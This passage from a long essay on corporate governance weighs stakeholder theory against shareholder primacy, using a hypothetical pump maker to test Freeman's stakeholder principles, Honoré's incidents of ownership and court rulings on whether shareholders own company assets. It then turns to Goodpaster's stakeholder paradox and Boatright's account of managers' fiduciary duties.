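| Entry and exit | Clear terms for joining, leaving and renegotiating | Machinists know in advance what notice and severance they will get |
| Governance | Unanimous consent to change the rules of the game | The shareholders can't rewrite the rules on closures alone |
| Externalities | Anyone on whom a contract imposes a cost may join it and renegotiate | Farmers downstream can bargain over the waste |
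| Contracting costs | All parties share the cost of making the contract | Alder helps pay for the union's advisers |
| Agency | Any agent serves the interests of all stakeholders | Managers may not act for the shareholders alone |
| Limited immortality | Managers run the company as if it can serve stakeholders over time | Nobody strips the factory for a quick gain |

People behind the veil would have good reason to choose some of these. Suppose the move that saves Alder $1 million a year leaves the 100 machinists earning $8,000 a year less each in other jobs, a total loss of $800,000. Someone who might be either a machinist or a shareholder could accept the move if Alder made up the machinists' losses, since $200,000 a year would remain. She would want clear terms of exit. But she wouldn't obviously want the machinists to have a veto, because compensation would already protect them and a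 veto might stop a move that could leave everyone better off.

The unanimity requirement is riskier still. If each of five groups has a 90 percent chance of accepting a worthwhile change, and they decide independently, all five will accept it only about 59 percent of the time. Each group could also hold out for a larger share. Freeman knew that many people disliked this principle, but he kept it because it stops some stakeholders from signing away the freedom of others. He allowed representatives to consent on stakeholders' behalf, which makes agreement easier to reach but brings back the problem of the twenty machinists whose own representative votes against them.

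His principle of externalities has a similar fault. If Alder hires the last experienced welder in town, a rival must pay more to bring one in from elsewhere, so a contract between two parties has imposed a cost on a third. Surely this does not entitle the rival to join the welder's contract. To critics who said that costs of this kind are everywhere, Freeman replied that we should base economics on a reasonable moral order rather than the reverse. This does not answer the objection, because a reasonable moral order must itself include a distinction between outbidding a rival and poisoning a farmer's water.

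The veil may also be unsuitable for companies. Rawls designed it for the basic institutions of a society, which people are mostly born into and can't easily leave, and he warned that the resulting principles might not suit private associations. A machinist can leave Alder, although he may lose a great deal by doing so. The veil by itself also does not rule out shareholder control. People behind it might choose such control if they believed that companies run for shareholders produced much more and that contracts and taxes would protect everyone else.

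### Freeman's turn to pragmatism

Freeman treated the doctrine of fair contracts as one of several possible moral foundations for running a company. He accepted that a conservative might call a contract fair simply because the parties agreed to it, and he thought that feminist or environmental ideas could also provide a moral basis. He opposed the separation thesis, his name for the assumption that business and ethical decisions can be cleanly separated. In his view, anyone who says that managers should maximize shareholders' wealth has taken a moral position and has to defend it like any other.

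This was a pragmatist approach. Pragmatists judge ideas largely by the difference they make in practice and doubt that ethics needs a single foundation. Freeman, Martin and Parmar, in *Stakeholder Capitalism* (2007), complained that the usual accounts of capitalism each put one group first, whether workers, governments, investors, managers or entrepreneurs. They argued that such accounts can be self-fulfilling, because "the way we talk affects what we see and how we live." A buyer at Alder who has learned to see every supplier as an opponent will squeeze the foundry, and the foundry may well start behaving like one. As a counterexample, they pointed to carmakers, which had spent two decades cutting the number of suppliers they used and building longer relationships with those that remained.

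In place of these accounts, Freeman and colleagues proposed a capitalism on "libertarian and pragmatist lines", in which adults create obligations by making voluntary agreements. Under its principles, companies should engage with all their stakeholders and treat competition as a result of people's freedom to choose, not as the starting point. The most demanding principle requires people whose agreement harms third parties to compensate those parties or negotiate a new agreement with everyone affected. This covers the farmers downstream but does less for a machinist who took the only job in town on a week's notice, since he agreed to those terms. Libertarians and their critics disagree about whether such an agreement is voluntary enough to bind him, and Freeman and colleagues did not settle the question.

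Francés argues that Freeman relied on the same moral basis as his opponents. Defenders of the classical theory of the firm also start from individual autonomy and rights, and they specify more precisely who owes what to whom. In their account, shareholders appoint managers, managers owe them what the contract promises, and everyone else relies on contracts and the law. Francés thinks talk of managers' responsibility to everyone is rhetoric unless it comes with an equally precise account. His charge fits the 2007 article even better than the Kantian essay, because a libertarian who values voluntary agreements has no objection to investors and managers agreeing to run a company for profit.

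Francés prefers to start from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who regarded justice as a set of conventions that people adopt because they need one another's cooperation and have limited goods to share. The people who make up a company are in that position, so they have reason to agree on how to divide what they produce. This argument yields obligations without appealing to dignity or natural rights, but it protects only people whose cooperation the others need. Hume said that if we lived among creatures too weak to make us feel their resentment, we would owe them gentle treatment but not, strictly speaking, justice. Machinists whom Alder can easily replace would be close to the position of those creatures, and they are the people the Kantian argument was meant to help.

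### Fairness among people who cooperate

In *Stakeholder Theory and Organizational Ethics* (2003), Phillips looked for a source of obligation that does not depend on consent. He had considered tacit consent, the idea that people agree to an arrangement by staying in it, but found the philosopher A. John Simmons's criticism of it too powerful. The book in which Simmons made that criticism also discussed Rawls's principle of fair play, which Phillips used as the basis for his theory.

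Suppose ten families share a well and take turns maintaining it. An eleventh draws water every day but never helps with the work. Although that family signed no agreement, it wrongs the others by taking advantage of their effort. Phillips argued that companies are similar cooperative schemes, and that where free-riding is possible, people who willingly accept the benefits of others' contributions owe them a fair return, roughly in proportion to what they have accepted.

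The principle identifies which stakeholders have a moral claim better than Freeman's early definition does. Alder owes fairness to its machinists, lenders and customers because it accepts contributions from them, but it accepts nothing from a rival or a terrorist group. Phillips calls the contributors "normative" stakeholders and groups like these "derivative" ones. He says that managers should still pay attention to derivative stakeholders, but only because of what they might do to the company and its normative stakeholders. Alder also owes compensation to a homeowner whose house is flooded by a faulty pump, even though she has contributed nothing. That duty arises because Alder damaged her property, and it doesn't depend on a theory of stakeholders.

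A defender of shareholder primacy will answer that Alder has already paid the machinists their wages, the foundry its price and the bank its interest, so nobody has taken a free ride. This is a good answer where the payment covered the whole contribution, but it is weaker where people gave more than their contracts required because they expected the relationship to last. If the foundry let Alder pay late through a bad year, or the machinists accepted a pay freeze to keep the factory open, Alder would be free-riding if it kept all the savings from a move. Fairness would then support a payment or a period of notice, but it would support a vote only if nothing less could secure a fair return. Phillips did not think the principle alone determines what each stakeholder should get, and he turned to theories of fair discussion to work that out.

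### How Freeman's governance proposals changed

Freeman proposed voluntary good conduct and a stakeholder board at about the same time, and only later gave up the idea of a stakeholder board. In 1983, the year the Kantian essay first appeared, Freeman and Reed argued that better conduct by directors was preferable to legally imposed changes to the board's structure. Congress was then considering a Corporate Democracy Act, and reformers wanted public officials or "public interest" directors on boards. Freeman and Reed thought that if directors negotiated with their critics, the pressure for such laws would subside. They saw merit in inviting stakeholders to take part in governance, and noted that some utilities had successfully used advisory groups when setting their rates. But they said they had not studied enough cases to recommend the practice without qualification.

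The difference probably reflects their different purposes. Freeman and Reed were advising directors on how to deal with hostile groups, which directors can do without giving up their seats. Evan and Freeman were asking what stakeholders had a right to, and a right gives stakeholders little protection if it depends on the directors' goodwill.

By 1994 Freeman was relying more on courts than on board seats. Alongside the doctrine of fair contracts, he proposed that the law should require directors to take reasonable care to run a company in its stakeholders' interests, and should let stakeholders sue directors who did not. Under that rule Alder's machinists would not elect any directors, but they could sue the board if it closed the factory without considering them. A judge would then have to decide how much consideration the law required.

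He later gave up legal reform as well, or at least stopped treating it as essential. The 2007 article blamed reliance on the state for leaving companies and their stakeholders without the imagination to resolve conflicts themselves. In a 2021 JUST Capital interview, *Despite Critics, There’s ‘No Going Back’ From Stakeholder Capitalism*, Freeman was asked whether stakeholder capitalism requires changes to a company's governance and bylaws. He replied that he didn't think such changes were necessary "at all". He described stakeholder capitalism as an account of how business works, and said that directors' duty of care to the corporation already gives them reason to attend to how it creates value for stakeholders.

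This last position is easier to adopt than the stakeholder board, and it avoids disputes over seats and vetoes. But the machinists still depend on directors whom only the shareholders elect. If Alder's board decides that the move is profitable even after the loss of goodwill, Freeman can say that it has overlooked a better plan, and he may be right. If there is no better plan, the machinists have only the protection of their contracts, the law and the directors' consciences, the same protection they would have under a tinged stockholder theory.

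## Whether shareholders own the company

The claim that shareholders own Alder Pumps may mean any of several things: that they own its factory, machines and cash; that they own Alder itself, the legal person that owns the factory; or only that they own their shares, which nobody disputes. Owning a factory gives very different rights from owning a share, so it helps to list the rights that ownership usually involves and then ask which of them shareholders have, and over what.

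### The incidents of ownership

In his 1961 essay "Ownership", the legal philosopher Tony Honoré broke full ownership down into eleven parts, which he called incidents. A woman who owns a van outright has all of them. She may possess it, keeping it under her control and other people out. She may use it, and she may manage it by deciding who else drives it and on what terms. If she rents it out, she keeps the income. She also has a right to the capital, so she may sell the van, give it away or scrap it. She has security, meaning nobody may take the van against her will as long as she can pay her debts. The van will pass to her heirs when she dies (transmissibility), and her ownership has no expiry date (absence of term). Ownership also brings burdens, since she must not use the van to harm people, and her creditors can get a court to seize it if she doesn't pay them (liability to execution).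 If she leases the van out for a year, the rights she gave up return to her when the lease ends, which Honoré called the residuary character of ownership.

Honoré did not require an owner to have all eleven incidents. A man who may not demolish his house because it is historic still owns it. The economist Kay, in *Is it meaningful to talk about the ownership of companies?* (2015), compares ownership to friendship because a relationship counts as either if it has enough of the usual features. The table applies Honoré's incidents to a woman who holds 1,000 of Alder's million shares, assuming Alder is listed on a stock exchange.

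| Incident | Over Alder's assets | Over Alder itself | Over her shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possession | No, and a guard may turn her away at the gate | No | In effect, through the share register |
| Use | No | No, she buys pumps on the same terms as anyone else | Yes, she can vote them or borrow against them |
| Management | No | Partly, through a thousandth of the votes for the board | Yes |
| Income | No | Partly, if the board declares a dividend | Yes |
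| Capital | No | Partly, through a claim on what is left if Alder closes | Yes, she can sell them or give them away |
| Security | No, Alder can sell a machine without asking her | Partly, since a majority can approve a merger that ends her stake | Mostly, though such a merger can cancel them in return for payment |
| Transmissibility | No | Yes, her stake passes to her heirs | Yes |
| Absence of term | No | Yes | Yes |
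| Duty to prevent harm | No, the duty is Alder's | No | It hardly arises |
| Liability to execution | No, her creditors can't take the machines | No | Yes |
| Residuary character | No, a leased machine comes back to Alder | Partly, if Alder closes and has paid its creditors | Yes, a lender's rights over them end when she repays the loan |

The shareholder has nearly all of Honoré's incidents of ownership over her shares and none over Alder's assets. Over Alder itself, she has two in full and five in part, and lacks four. Kay is stricter, finding that shareholders have two of the incidents, partly have three and lack six. He doesn't say which incidents fall into each group, but he calls shareholders' right to appoint the managers "largely theoretical", whereas in the table a vote counts as a small part of management.

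The two incidents that she has in full over Alder are weak evidence of ownership. Some bonds also have no repayment date and pass to the holder's heirs, but nobody thinks the bondholder owns the borrower. Management, income and capital matter more, because they are most of what people want from owning a business. Her share of each is small mainly because she holds so few shares, and counting her incidents doesn't show what someone with all the shares would have.

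Her ownership of the shares is also simpler than most people's. Kay points out that the rights in a single share are usually split among several people. If an Alder machinist's pension fund invests in Alder, a bank's name may appear on the share register, while a fund manager decides when to sell, someone else decides how to vote, and the machinist eventually gets the money. It is also hard to say that anyone possesses a share. In *Enviroco Ltd v Farstad Supply A/S* (2009), an English judge explained that, strictly speaking, nobody can pledge shares to a bank, because a pledge requires a physical object and shares are "a bundle of rights".

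### What the courts have decided

English courts have settled that shareholders do not own a company's assets, even when they hold every share. Macaura, a landowner in what is now Northern Ireland, sold the timber on his estate to a company in return for all its shares. He then insured the timber in his own name, and a fire destroyed it. In *Macaura v Northern Assurance Co Ltd* (1925), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the insurers did not have to pay him. The timber belonged to the company, and Macaura had neither a legal nor an equitable interest in it. (A child has an equitable interest in money that a trustee holds for her.) The fire cost him money by making his shares worth less, but only the company could insure the timber as its own.

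The 1948 ruling, *Short v Treasury Commissioners*, arose from the British government's compulsory purchase of all the shares in Short Brothers, an aircraft maker, during the Second World War. The shareholders argued that the government had in effect taken the whole business and should pay what it was worth, which they put above the total market price of the shares. The Court of Appeal rejected this because shareholders "are not, in the eye of the law, part owners of the undertaking". Kay reports that the House of Lords unequivocally reaffirmed the point in 2003. That case was about tax. According to the Law Gazette's *Advance corporation tax*, Laird Group had bought all the shares in another company in June 1990 and used a dividend from it that December to reduce its tax bill.

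Kay quotes the 1948 ruling with the word "company" in place of "undertaking". An undertaking is the business that a company carries on. The Court of Appeal's words therefore mean that Alder's shareholders do not own its pump business. The ruling does not settle whether they own Alder, the legal person that carries on the business.

Later courts have kept to the rule in cases where it was inconvenient. When Yasmin Prest divorced, her husband controlled several companies that owned seven houses in Britain, and the trial judge ordered the companies to transfer the houses to her. In *Prest v Petrodel Resources Ltd* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that controlling the companies did not make the husband the owner of their houses. She still got the houses, because he and his companies had refused to produce evidence, and the court inferred from this that the companies held the houses on trust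 for him.

The rule also stops shareholders from suing over a company's losses. If a steel merchant defrauds Alder of $1 million and its shares fall, the shareholders are poorer, but only Alder can sue. The UK Supreme Court confirmed this in *Sevilleja v Marex Financial* (2020). Hailsham Chambers' *Sevilleja v Marex Financial Ltd Case Note* explains that a share is a right to participate in the company, not the equivalent of a proportionate part of its assets.

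For almost 140 years, English law made an exception for shareholders in a lawsuit against their company. They could see legal advice it had received earlier, on the theory that the company had paid for the advice with their property. After a merger in the Jardine Matheson group, some investors who had voted against it lost their shares and were offered $33 for each. They went to court for more and asked to see the group's legal advice. In *Jardine Strategic Limited v Oasis Investments II Master Fund Ltd* (2025), an appeal from Bermuda, the Privy Council abolished the exception for England and Wales as well as Bermuda. It held that giving shareholders a proprietary interest in company assets was "wholly inconsistent" with treating a company as a person separate from its members.

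Separate personality explains all these decisions, because property that belongs to the company does not belong to its shareholders. Limited liability supports the same conclusion. In 1897 the House of Lords refused to make a bootmaker named Salomon pay the debts of a failed company in which he held nearly all the shares. The barrister Wilson, in *Stripping away the veil of deceit*, reads the case as establishing that A. Salomon & Co Ltd was a separate person from Mr Salomon. If he had owned the company's boots and leather directly, he would have been running the business himself and would have owed its debts. Ellerman (2020), in *Fallacies of Corporate Analysis*, argues that shareholders do not own the company's assets for the same reason that they do not owe its liabilities. A shareholder who claims to own Alder's factory because she holds shares in Alder would have to explain why she does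 not also owe its $5 million bank loan.

### Rival accounts of what shareholders own

Kay concludes that nobody owns a company, just as nobody owns the River Thames. He thinks a Martian who learned what people on Earth mean by ownership would say that a company's senior executives own it. The American law professor Lynn Stout reached a similar view through a different argument. She wrote that companies "own themselves, just as human beings own themselves". David Ciepley and Jean-Philippe Robé also stress that shareholders own shares and the company owns everything else.

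The philosopher Alan Strudler defended a version of this view in *What to Do with Corporate Wealth?* (2017), to which von Kriegstein replied in *Shareholder Ownership Is Irrelevant for Shareholder Primacy* (2020). Stout and the economist Margaret Blair had argued that shareholders can't be owners because they lack the control that ownership requires. Strudler avoided relying on this argument because he thought nobody could settle how much control shareholders have. He pointed out that the directors of a nonprofit control it at least as much as shareholders control a company, yet plainly do not own it. Von Kriegstein rightly found this puzzling. The example shows that control isn't enough for ownership, but Stout and Blair had claimed only that it is necessary. They could agree with Strudler about the nonprofit and add that an owner must also be able to sell.

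Strudler argued mainly that people who buy shares receive no promise, explicit or implied, that they will own the firm. He concluded that once a company has kept its contracts and given shareholders a reasonable return, its executives may use the remaining wealth for the general good. If $800,000 a year is a reasonable return on Alder's shares, its managers could buy the river filter even if it never paid for itself. Strudler's claim that nobody owns a company's assets is harder to accept, because the judges in the timber case had no doubt that the company owned the timber.

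Ellerman distinguishes a company from a firm, by which he means a business in operation. In the early 1950s Briggs Manufacturing made car bodies for the carmaker Packard at a plant in Detroit. Chrysler bought Briggs's American plants in 1953 and leased that one to Packard. Packard then managed the workers and owned the bodies made there, although Chrysler owned the plant. So the right to run a factory and keep its product depends on contracts, and belongs to whoever hires the workers and rents or owns the equipment. Usually the owners of capital hire labor, because they have more bargaining power, but workers could in principle rent the capital. Alder's ownership of a casting machine lets it forbid people to use the machine, but it needs a contract of employment to order anyone to operate it.

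Ellerman thinks that Stout, Ciepley and Robé overstated the importance of the fact that shareholders don't own the company's assets. Members of an incorporated birdwatching society don't own its funds either, but they still elect its officers. He thinks shareholders own memberships, and he objects to saying that they own only share certificates, which he compares to treating citizenship as the ownership of a passport. A shareholder's vote is property because she can sell it with her share or leave it to her children, whereas a resident's vote in town elections is a personal right that ends when she dies. Ellerman would prefer membership to belong to the employees, because they are the only people a company's managers govern.

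Other legal scholars defend a moderate form of the traditional view, in which shareholders are real owners with limited rights. Owners can often give up some of the usual rights of ownership and remain owners. A landlord who has let a house on a fifty-year lease can't live in it during that time, but she still owns it. On this view, ownership may not settle any particular dispute about how to govern a company, but it gives shareholders' claims more weight than they would otherwise have.

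*The Reality of Shareholder Ownership* (Wallace, 2024) argues that shareholders own the company. Blair and others had reasoned that they do not, because a company has its own property, its shareholders are not liable for its debts, and its directors are not their agents. Wallace answers that these features are compatible with ownership, since all of them were present when Roman masters owned slaves who ran businesses. A slave could run a shop or a bank with a fund of property called a peculium, without acting as the master's agent. If the business failed, its creditors could claim only what was in the peculium, plus anything the master had taken out to cheat them. The master could claim only what remained after the creditors had been paid.

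Wallace's comparison refutes Blair's inference, because it describes someone who was an owner despite all three features. He also argues that we should expect such features where someone owns a person who runs a business. That is less convincing, because an incorporated birdwatching society also has its own property and members who do not owe its debts, and nobody owns the society. He also cites a sentence in Australia's Corporations Act, "The shareholders of a company own the company", but it comes from a plain-language guide for small businesses and, unlike the English rulings, did not decide a dispute. His list of what a sole shareholder can do is better evidence.

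### A sole shareholder and a holder of one share

Suppose an engineer buys all of Alder's million shares. According to Wallace, a sole shareholder can change the company's constitution, appoint its board, sell control of it to anyone, or close it while it is solvent and keep what remains after paying the creditors. In Delaware she would need the board's cooperation for some of this, but she can replace directors who refuse. Suppose instead that a student holds one share and strangers hold the rest. The student has a millionth of the votes, receives 80 cents in a year when the board pays out $800,000, and can sell the share.

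Kay's account fits the student, whose friends would think she was joking if she said she owned a pump company, but it fits the engineer badly. The engineer can sell Alder, which nobody can do with the Thames, and she can dismiss the executives the Martian would point to. Von Kriegstein makes the same objection to Strudler, whose examples all involve people who buy a few shares. When one firm buys every share in another, people say it has acquired the other firm. But if owning all the shares makes someone the owner of a company, Strudler has to explain why owning 0.01 percent of the shares does not make someone the owner of 0.01 percent of the company.

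The best explanation is that income divides in proportion to shares but control does not. The student's 80 cents is exactly a millionth of what the engineer would receive, but the student has practically no control. Under ordinary voting rules, someone with 500,001 shares can elect every director, and the holders of the other 499,999 may elect none. Both intuitions are sound, because enough shares held together give a power that none of them carries separately.

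Wallace would reply that the shareholders own Alder as a group. Roman slaves sometimes had several masters, and each master's rights were limited by those of the others, but this did not make the slave any freer. He is right about the group, since a million people who voted together could do whatever the engineer can do. But the student has weaker rights than an ordinary co-owner. If ten cousins inherit a house, each may normally use it, and any of them can usually ask a court to divide or sell it if they quarrel. The student may not use the factory, and she can't have Alder sold merely because she dislikes the other shareholders.

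On the moderate view, the engineer is an owner with many rights and the student is an owner with few. The view is hard to refute because it can accommodate both cases, but it makes the word "owner" less informative. Calling the student an owner in a limited sense doesn't specify what she is entitled to.

Suppose Alder leases its factory for five years to a cooperative formed by its machinists. The cooperative then decides what to make and owns the pumps, and Alder receives rent. The engineer's and the student's shares would give them no say over the work, which supports Ellerman's claim that authority over workers comes from contracts. Ordinarily, though, the engineer decides who signs contracts on Alder's behalf, because she chooses the board. She bought that power and can sell it, so it is a property right even though authority over the machinists isn't. Ellerman can accept this, since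 he regards shareholders' memberships as property.

It is therefore fair to say that the engineer owns Alder, or that all its shareholders together do, as long as nobody takes this to mean that they own the factory. The phrase is misleading when applied to the student. Kay would rather drop the word "own" altogether, which would avoid some confusion, but people would still need a name for what the engineer bought.

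### If shareholders did own the company

Even if shareholders own the company in whatever sense Friedman's premise requires, it does not follow that directors must serve them. Wallace himself draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that the law should forbid the ownership of companies. He holds that a suitably organized group is a moral person, able to understand and respond to duties, and that owning such a person is slavery. On his account, companies pursue profit at other people's expense because shareholders make them, by threatening directors' positions and rewarding managers with stock options.

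Few people will accept that Alder is a slave. If it closed, and everyone who worked for it, lent to it or bought from it received full compensation, it is hard to see who could still complain. But the comparison does expose a gap in the ownership argument, because legal ownership carries moral weight only if something justifies it. Roman masters had valid legal title to their slaves, but that title gave them no moral right to the slaves' earnings.

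Donaldson and Preston built their defense of stakeholder theory on this point, beginning with the limits on property. Honoré had included the duty to prevent harm among the incidents of ownership, so restrictions on harmful use are part of ownership from the start. A ban on poisoning the river would take away nothing that Alder's shareholders owned, because they never had a right to poison it.

Donaldson and Preston then asked what justifies property. Philosophers have proposed several answers, including effort, need and agreement, but Donaldson and Preston thought that none was adequate alone and that a sound theory would have to combine several. The same considerations also apply to people who hold no shares. A machinist who has spent fifteen years building up Alder's business can appeal to effort. The town can appeal to its need for clean water, and customers can appeal to what Alder led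 them to expect when they bought its pumps. Donaldson and Preston concluded that the principles that justify property also support the claims of stakeholders. They found this ironic because people had usually cited property rights to defend shareholders.

The part about harm is correct, but it gives stakeholder theory little support. Like Langtry's moral limits on managers, it restricts what Alder may do without settling whose interests Alder should serve.

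The part about justification is more fundamental because it means shareholders cannot treat their property rights as beyond question. But a principle that can justify a property right does not by itself give anyone that right. If effort did, a tenant who had spent years improving a garden would own part of it. Wages may already have fairly rewarded the machinist's effort, and the town can meet many of its needs through taxes and pollution laws. Donaldson and Preston's argument is most useful to legislators, who decide what rights a share should carry. They could consider effort and need and give workers half the seats on a supervisory board, as Germany has done in its large companies. The argument gives less guidance to an Alder director who must decide under existing rules whether to close the factory.

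Von Kriegstein disputes the assumption, which he attributes to Strudler, that shareholder primacy would be correct if shareholders owned the firm and fails because they don't. Strudler accepted that shareholders own their shares and entrust managers with protecting these investments, and that managers therefore owe them a fiduciary duty. Von Kriegstein asks why it should matter whether shareholders entrust managers with a firm or with shares in one. If a manager must seek the highest return when a woman entrusts him with her whole firm, it is unclear why he may settle for a reasonable return when she entrusts him with shares. In both cases she has entrusted her property to him and is vulnerable to what he does with it.

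Von Kriegstein considers one possible answer, that a firm's owner hires an agent, and an agent's duties are stricter. But an agent takes instructions, and most shareholders never speak to the managers. He concludes that ownership is irrelevant. Strudler may be right or wrong that managers can spend some of the company's wealth on good causes, whether shareholders own the company or only their shares.

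The two cases that von Kriegstein compares differ in an important way. A fund manager who looks after a woman's Alder shares is looking after her property, but Alder's directors are not, because she keeps her shares and the factory belongs to Alder. If she bought the shares from another investor, Alder never received her money. It is therefore doubtful that she has entrusted the directors with anything she owns, although she plainly depends on them. This doubt supports von Kriegstein's argument as much as it weakens it, because it concerns what creates a fiduciary duty, a question that the philosopher John Boatright has pressed. Proving that she owned a thousandth of Alder would not answer that question.

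Some economists and lawyers who favor running companies for profit have reached a similar view of ownership. Wallace quotes the economist Eugene Fama, who wrote in 1980 that "ownership of the firm is an irrelevant concept", and the law professor Stephen Bainbridge, who defended maximizing shareholders' wealth while rejecting the idea that a company is something that can be owned. Both treat the company as a web of contracts. Proving that shareholders do not own the company would therefore refute Friedman's premise, but not the case these writers make for running companies for profit.

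Honoré's list creates a further problem for the argument from ownership. If ownership is just a bundle of separate rights, we have to know which rights shareholders have, or ought to have, before we can say whether they are owners. Von Kriegstein therefore thinks it is circular to infer shareholder primacy from ownership. Suppose someone argues that directors must serve Alder's shareholders because the shareholders own Alder. If part of what he means by "own" is that directors must serve them, he has assumed his conclusion. If he means only that they can vote, sell their shares and receive dividends, the duty does not follow. He can avoid the circularity by saying that ownership has some core from which the other rights follow, but then he has to say what the core is and show that shareholders have it.

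### What survives of the ownership argument

The first premise, that shareholders own the company, is false if it means that they own the company's assets. It is defensible if it refers to the power that comes with holding all the shares, or enough to choose the board. The shareholders of a listed company hold that power only as a group, and most never exercise it together.

The second premise, that owners may have their property run for their own benefit, holds only as a limited permission. Alder's shareholders do nothing wrong merely by electing directors who promise to seek profit honestly and within the law. They need only the right to vote to do this, so it doesn't require them to own the factory.

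Share ownership does not by itself establish that directors must run the company for its shareholders. An engineer who owns every share can dismiss directors who disobey her, but that power does not show that disobedience would wrong her. If, when she appointed them, they promised to pursue profit, they owe her that because of the promise, and would owe it even if she had never owned a share. A defender of shareholder primacy can still argue from such promises, from the special position of investors, or from the benefits of giving control to those who bear the residual risk.

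The failure of the ownership argument does not make the machinists or Alder's other stakeholders its owners. If nobody owns the company, nobody can claim its profits as an owner. Ellerman notes that some critics appeal to the state instead. They argue that companies owe society something in return because governments create them and grant them limited liability. He replies that governments create all legal rights, including the right to own a house, and that this hardly shows that every private institution must serve the government's purposes. The machinists' claims have to rest on how Alder has treated them and what it has led them to expect, whoever owns the shares.

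## Whether managers owe shareholders a special duty

Defenders of shareholder primacy can still argue that managers owe shareholders loyalty, even if they concede that shareholders don't own Alder Pumps. Shareholders put up money that they can't demand back, and they rely on managers to look after it. In 1983 Freeman and Reed described this obligation as long-standing "gospel", and noted that people compared managers and shareholders to trustees and the beneficiaries of a trust. If the comparison holds, managers who spend Alder's money on the machinists betray the shareholders even if they mean well, regardless of who owns the factory.

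### Goodpaster's stakeholder paradox

The American philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster thought this loyalty put managers in a difficult position. In *Business Ethics and Stakeholder Analysis* (1991), he distinguished stakeholder analysis, in which managers work out whom a decision affects and how, from stakeholder synthesis, in which they use that information to decide. Analysis commits them to very little, since Alder's managers could list everything the machinists stand to lose from the factory's closure and then use the list to prepare for a strike.

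Managers who take a strategic approach to synthesis treat stakeholders as means to shareholders' returns, so Alder would offer severance pay only if a strike would cost more. Goodpaster called this "business without ethics". Managers who take a multi-fiduciary approach act as fiduciaries for every group, as Evan and Freeman's stakeholder fiduciary principle required. Goodpaster called that "ethics without business", because investors who had expected managers to work for them would get no more loyalty than anyone else. His stakeholder paradox is that ethics seems to require managers to go beyond the strategic approach, while their duty to investors seems to forbid the multi-fiduciary one.

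Goodpaster's solution was to keep the special duty to shareholders but deny that it excuses managers from ordinary morality. He named his principle after a Latin legal maxim, *nemo dat quod non habet*, meaning that nobody can give what he does not have. Alder's shareholders have no right to poison the river or lie to the machinists, so they can't pass such a right to the managers. In *Humanity Constrains Loyalty*, Rogge (2021) similarly argues that human rights restrict what a director's duty of loyalty can require.

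Goodpaster's principle rules out the worst conduct a strategic manager might consider, but it is less helpful in judging an honest closure. Under it, if a decent sole proprietor could shut the factory after giving fair notice, Alder's managers could too. Whether they may do more for the machinists at the shareholders' expense depends on how strong the duty to shareholders is and where it comes from.

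### Boatright's search for a basis

Boatright (1994), in *Fiduciary Duties and the Shareholder-Management Relation*, asked what was so special about shareholders. He rejected ownership as the basis of managers' fiduciary duty to them, and then considered whether managers had a contract with shareholders or acted as their agents.

Alder's managers sign employment contracts with Alder. Most of its shareholders bought their shares from other investors and have never dealt with the managers. The legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued that managers still make shareholders an implicit promise, because people buy shares expecting managers to put their returns first. Von Kriegstein (2015), in *Shareholder Primacy and Deontology*, replies that charters and executives' contracts rarely mention maximizing profit, and that courts rarely enforce it, so it is hard to see why the expectation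 would be reasonable. An expectation is also weaker than a promise. Alder's machinists may have expected the factory to stay open, but few defenders of shareholder primacy would say this alone obliges the managers to keep it open.

The argument that managers owe shareholders a special duty as their agents fails because shareholders do not give managers instructions. Open Casebook explains that managers are legally the corporation's agents, and are agents of the shareholders only in the economic sense of ultimately working for them. Boatright pointed out that economists describe a company as a web of contracts to explain how people behave. Their description doesn't establish that anyone has made a contract that creates obligations.

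Boatright concluded that the duty rests on public policy. To the extent that managers should be loyal to shareholders, it is because the arrangement is good for society. He found this idea in the exchange between Berle and Dodd in the 1930s. Berle warned that managers would answer to nobody if the law released them from their duty to shareholders before anyone had devised an enforceable duty to someone else. Rhee (2025) still describes fiduciary duty as the most important legal tool for limiting the losses that managers cause when they act in their own interest.

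If Boatright is right, shareholders cannot complain of injustice merely because a legislature decides that future directors will also owe duties to workers. But it doesn't follow that Alder's managers may weigh everyone's interests afresh in each decision. A defense lawyer must be loyal to a client she believes guilty, and the usual justification is that the public benefits from a system in which lawyers behave this way. Yet she can't abandon him whenever she thinks the public would gain from a conviction. Managers' loyalty to shareholders might likewise be justified by its public benefits and still bind them in each decision.

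Boatright thought that managers owed shareholders a strict duty on a limited range of matters, such as fraud and self-dealing, and could consider other groups in ordinary business decisions. His public policy argument is compatible with that division, but also with a broader duty to shareholders if that had better results.

### The separation thesis

Freeman agreed with Boatright that there was no paradox, but gave his own explanation in *The Politics of Stakeholder Theory* (1994). He argued that Goodpaster had relied on the separation thesis, which divides business decisions from ethical ones. Without that assumption, business and ethics are inseparable, so Alder's managers make both a business choice and a moral one whether they close the factory and give the savings to shareholders or keep it open and pay for it out of sales. Freeman thought the thesis suited academics in both fields,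 because finance academics could claim that their textbooks were immune from moral criticism and ethicists could judge business from outside.

The conflict remains even when we describe it in moral terms. Suppose Alder's founders promised the original buyers of its shares that they would seek the highest lawful return. Years later, managers promised the machinists that if they accepted a pay freeze, the factory would stay open for five years. If moving the factory now would save $1 million a year, the managers can't keep both promises. Both promises are about business and both create moral obligations, so we can see the conflict without accepting the separation thesis. Freeman acknowledged in a note that his colleague Patricia Werhane had made a related point, that Goodpaster's own account of corporate morality did not require the thesis. He answered that Goodpaster's formulation of the paradox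 showed that Goodpaster accepted the thesis anyway. That answer criticizes how Goodpaster described the conflict, but it doesn't remove the conflict between the managers' two promises.

*In Defense of a Paradox* (Goodpaster and Holloran, 1994) replied to Boatright that some paradoxes are better preserved than resolved. It drew on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's work on the tension between caring especially for particular people and caring impartially for everyone. A father faces that tension when he spends $5,000 straightening his daughter's teeth, though the money could save a stranger's child from a serious disease, and his dilemma doesn't come from confusing business with ethics. Goodpaster and Holloran treated ethics as a constraint on the company's objective rather than as a further objective.

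Freeman's argument shows that a manager who says that closing the factory is "just business" has given no reason for favoring shareholders, and still owes the machinists one. It may also encourage managers to look for a plan that suits both groups before assuming that none exists. But if no such plan exists, managers need to know which obligation is stronger, and they can't determine that by denying the separation thesis.

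Thomas Donaldson tried to show that managers' duty to shareholders cannot conflict with their obligations under stakeholder theory. According to the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*, he reasoned that if managers ought to satisfy both, they must be able to, because nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Even if that principle is correct, it may only show that one of the supposed duties has to give way. For example, if a man promises to spend the same evening at his friends' house and at his in-laws' house, his promises don't make it possible to do both.

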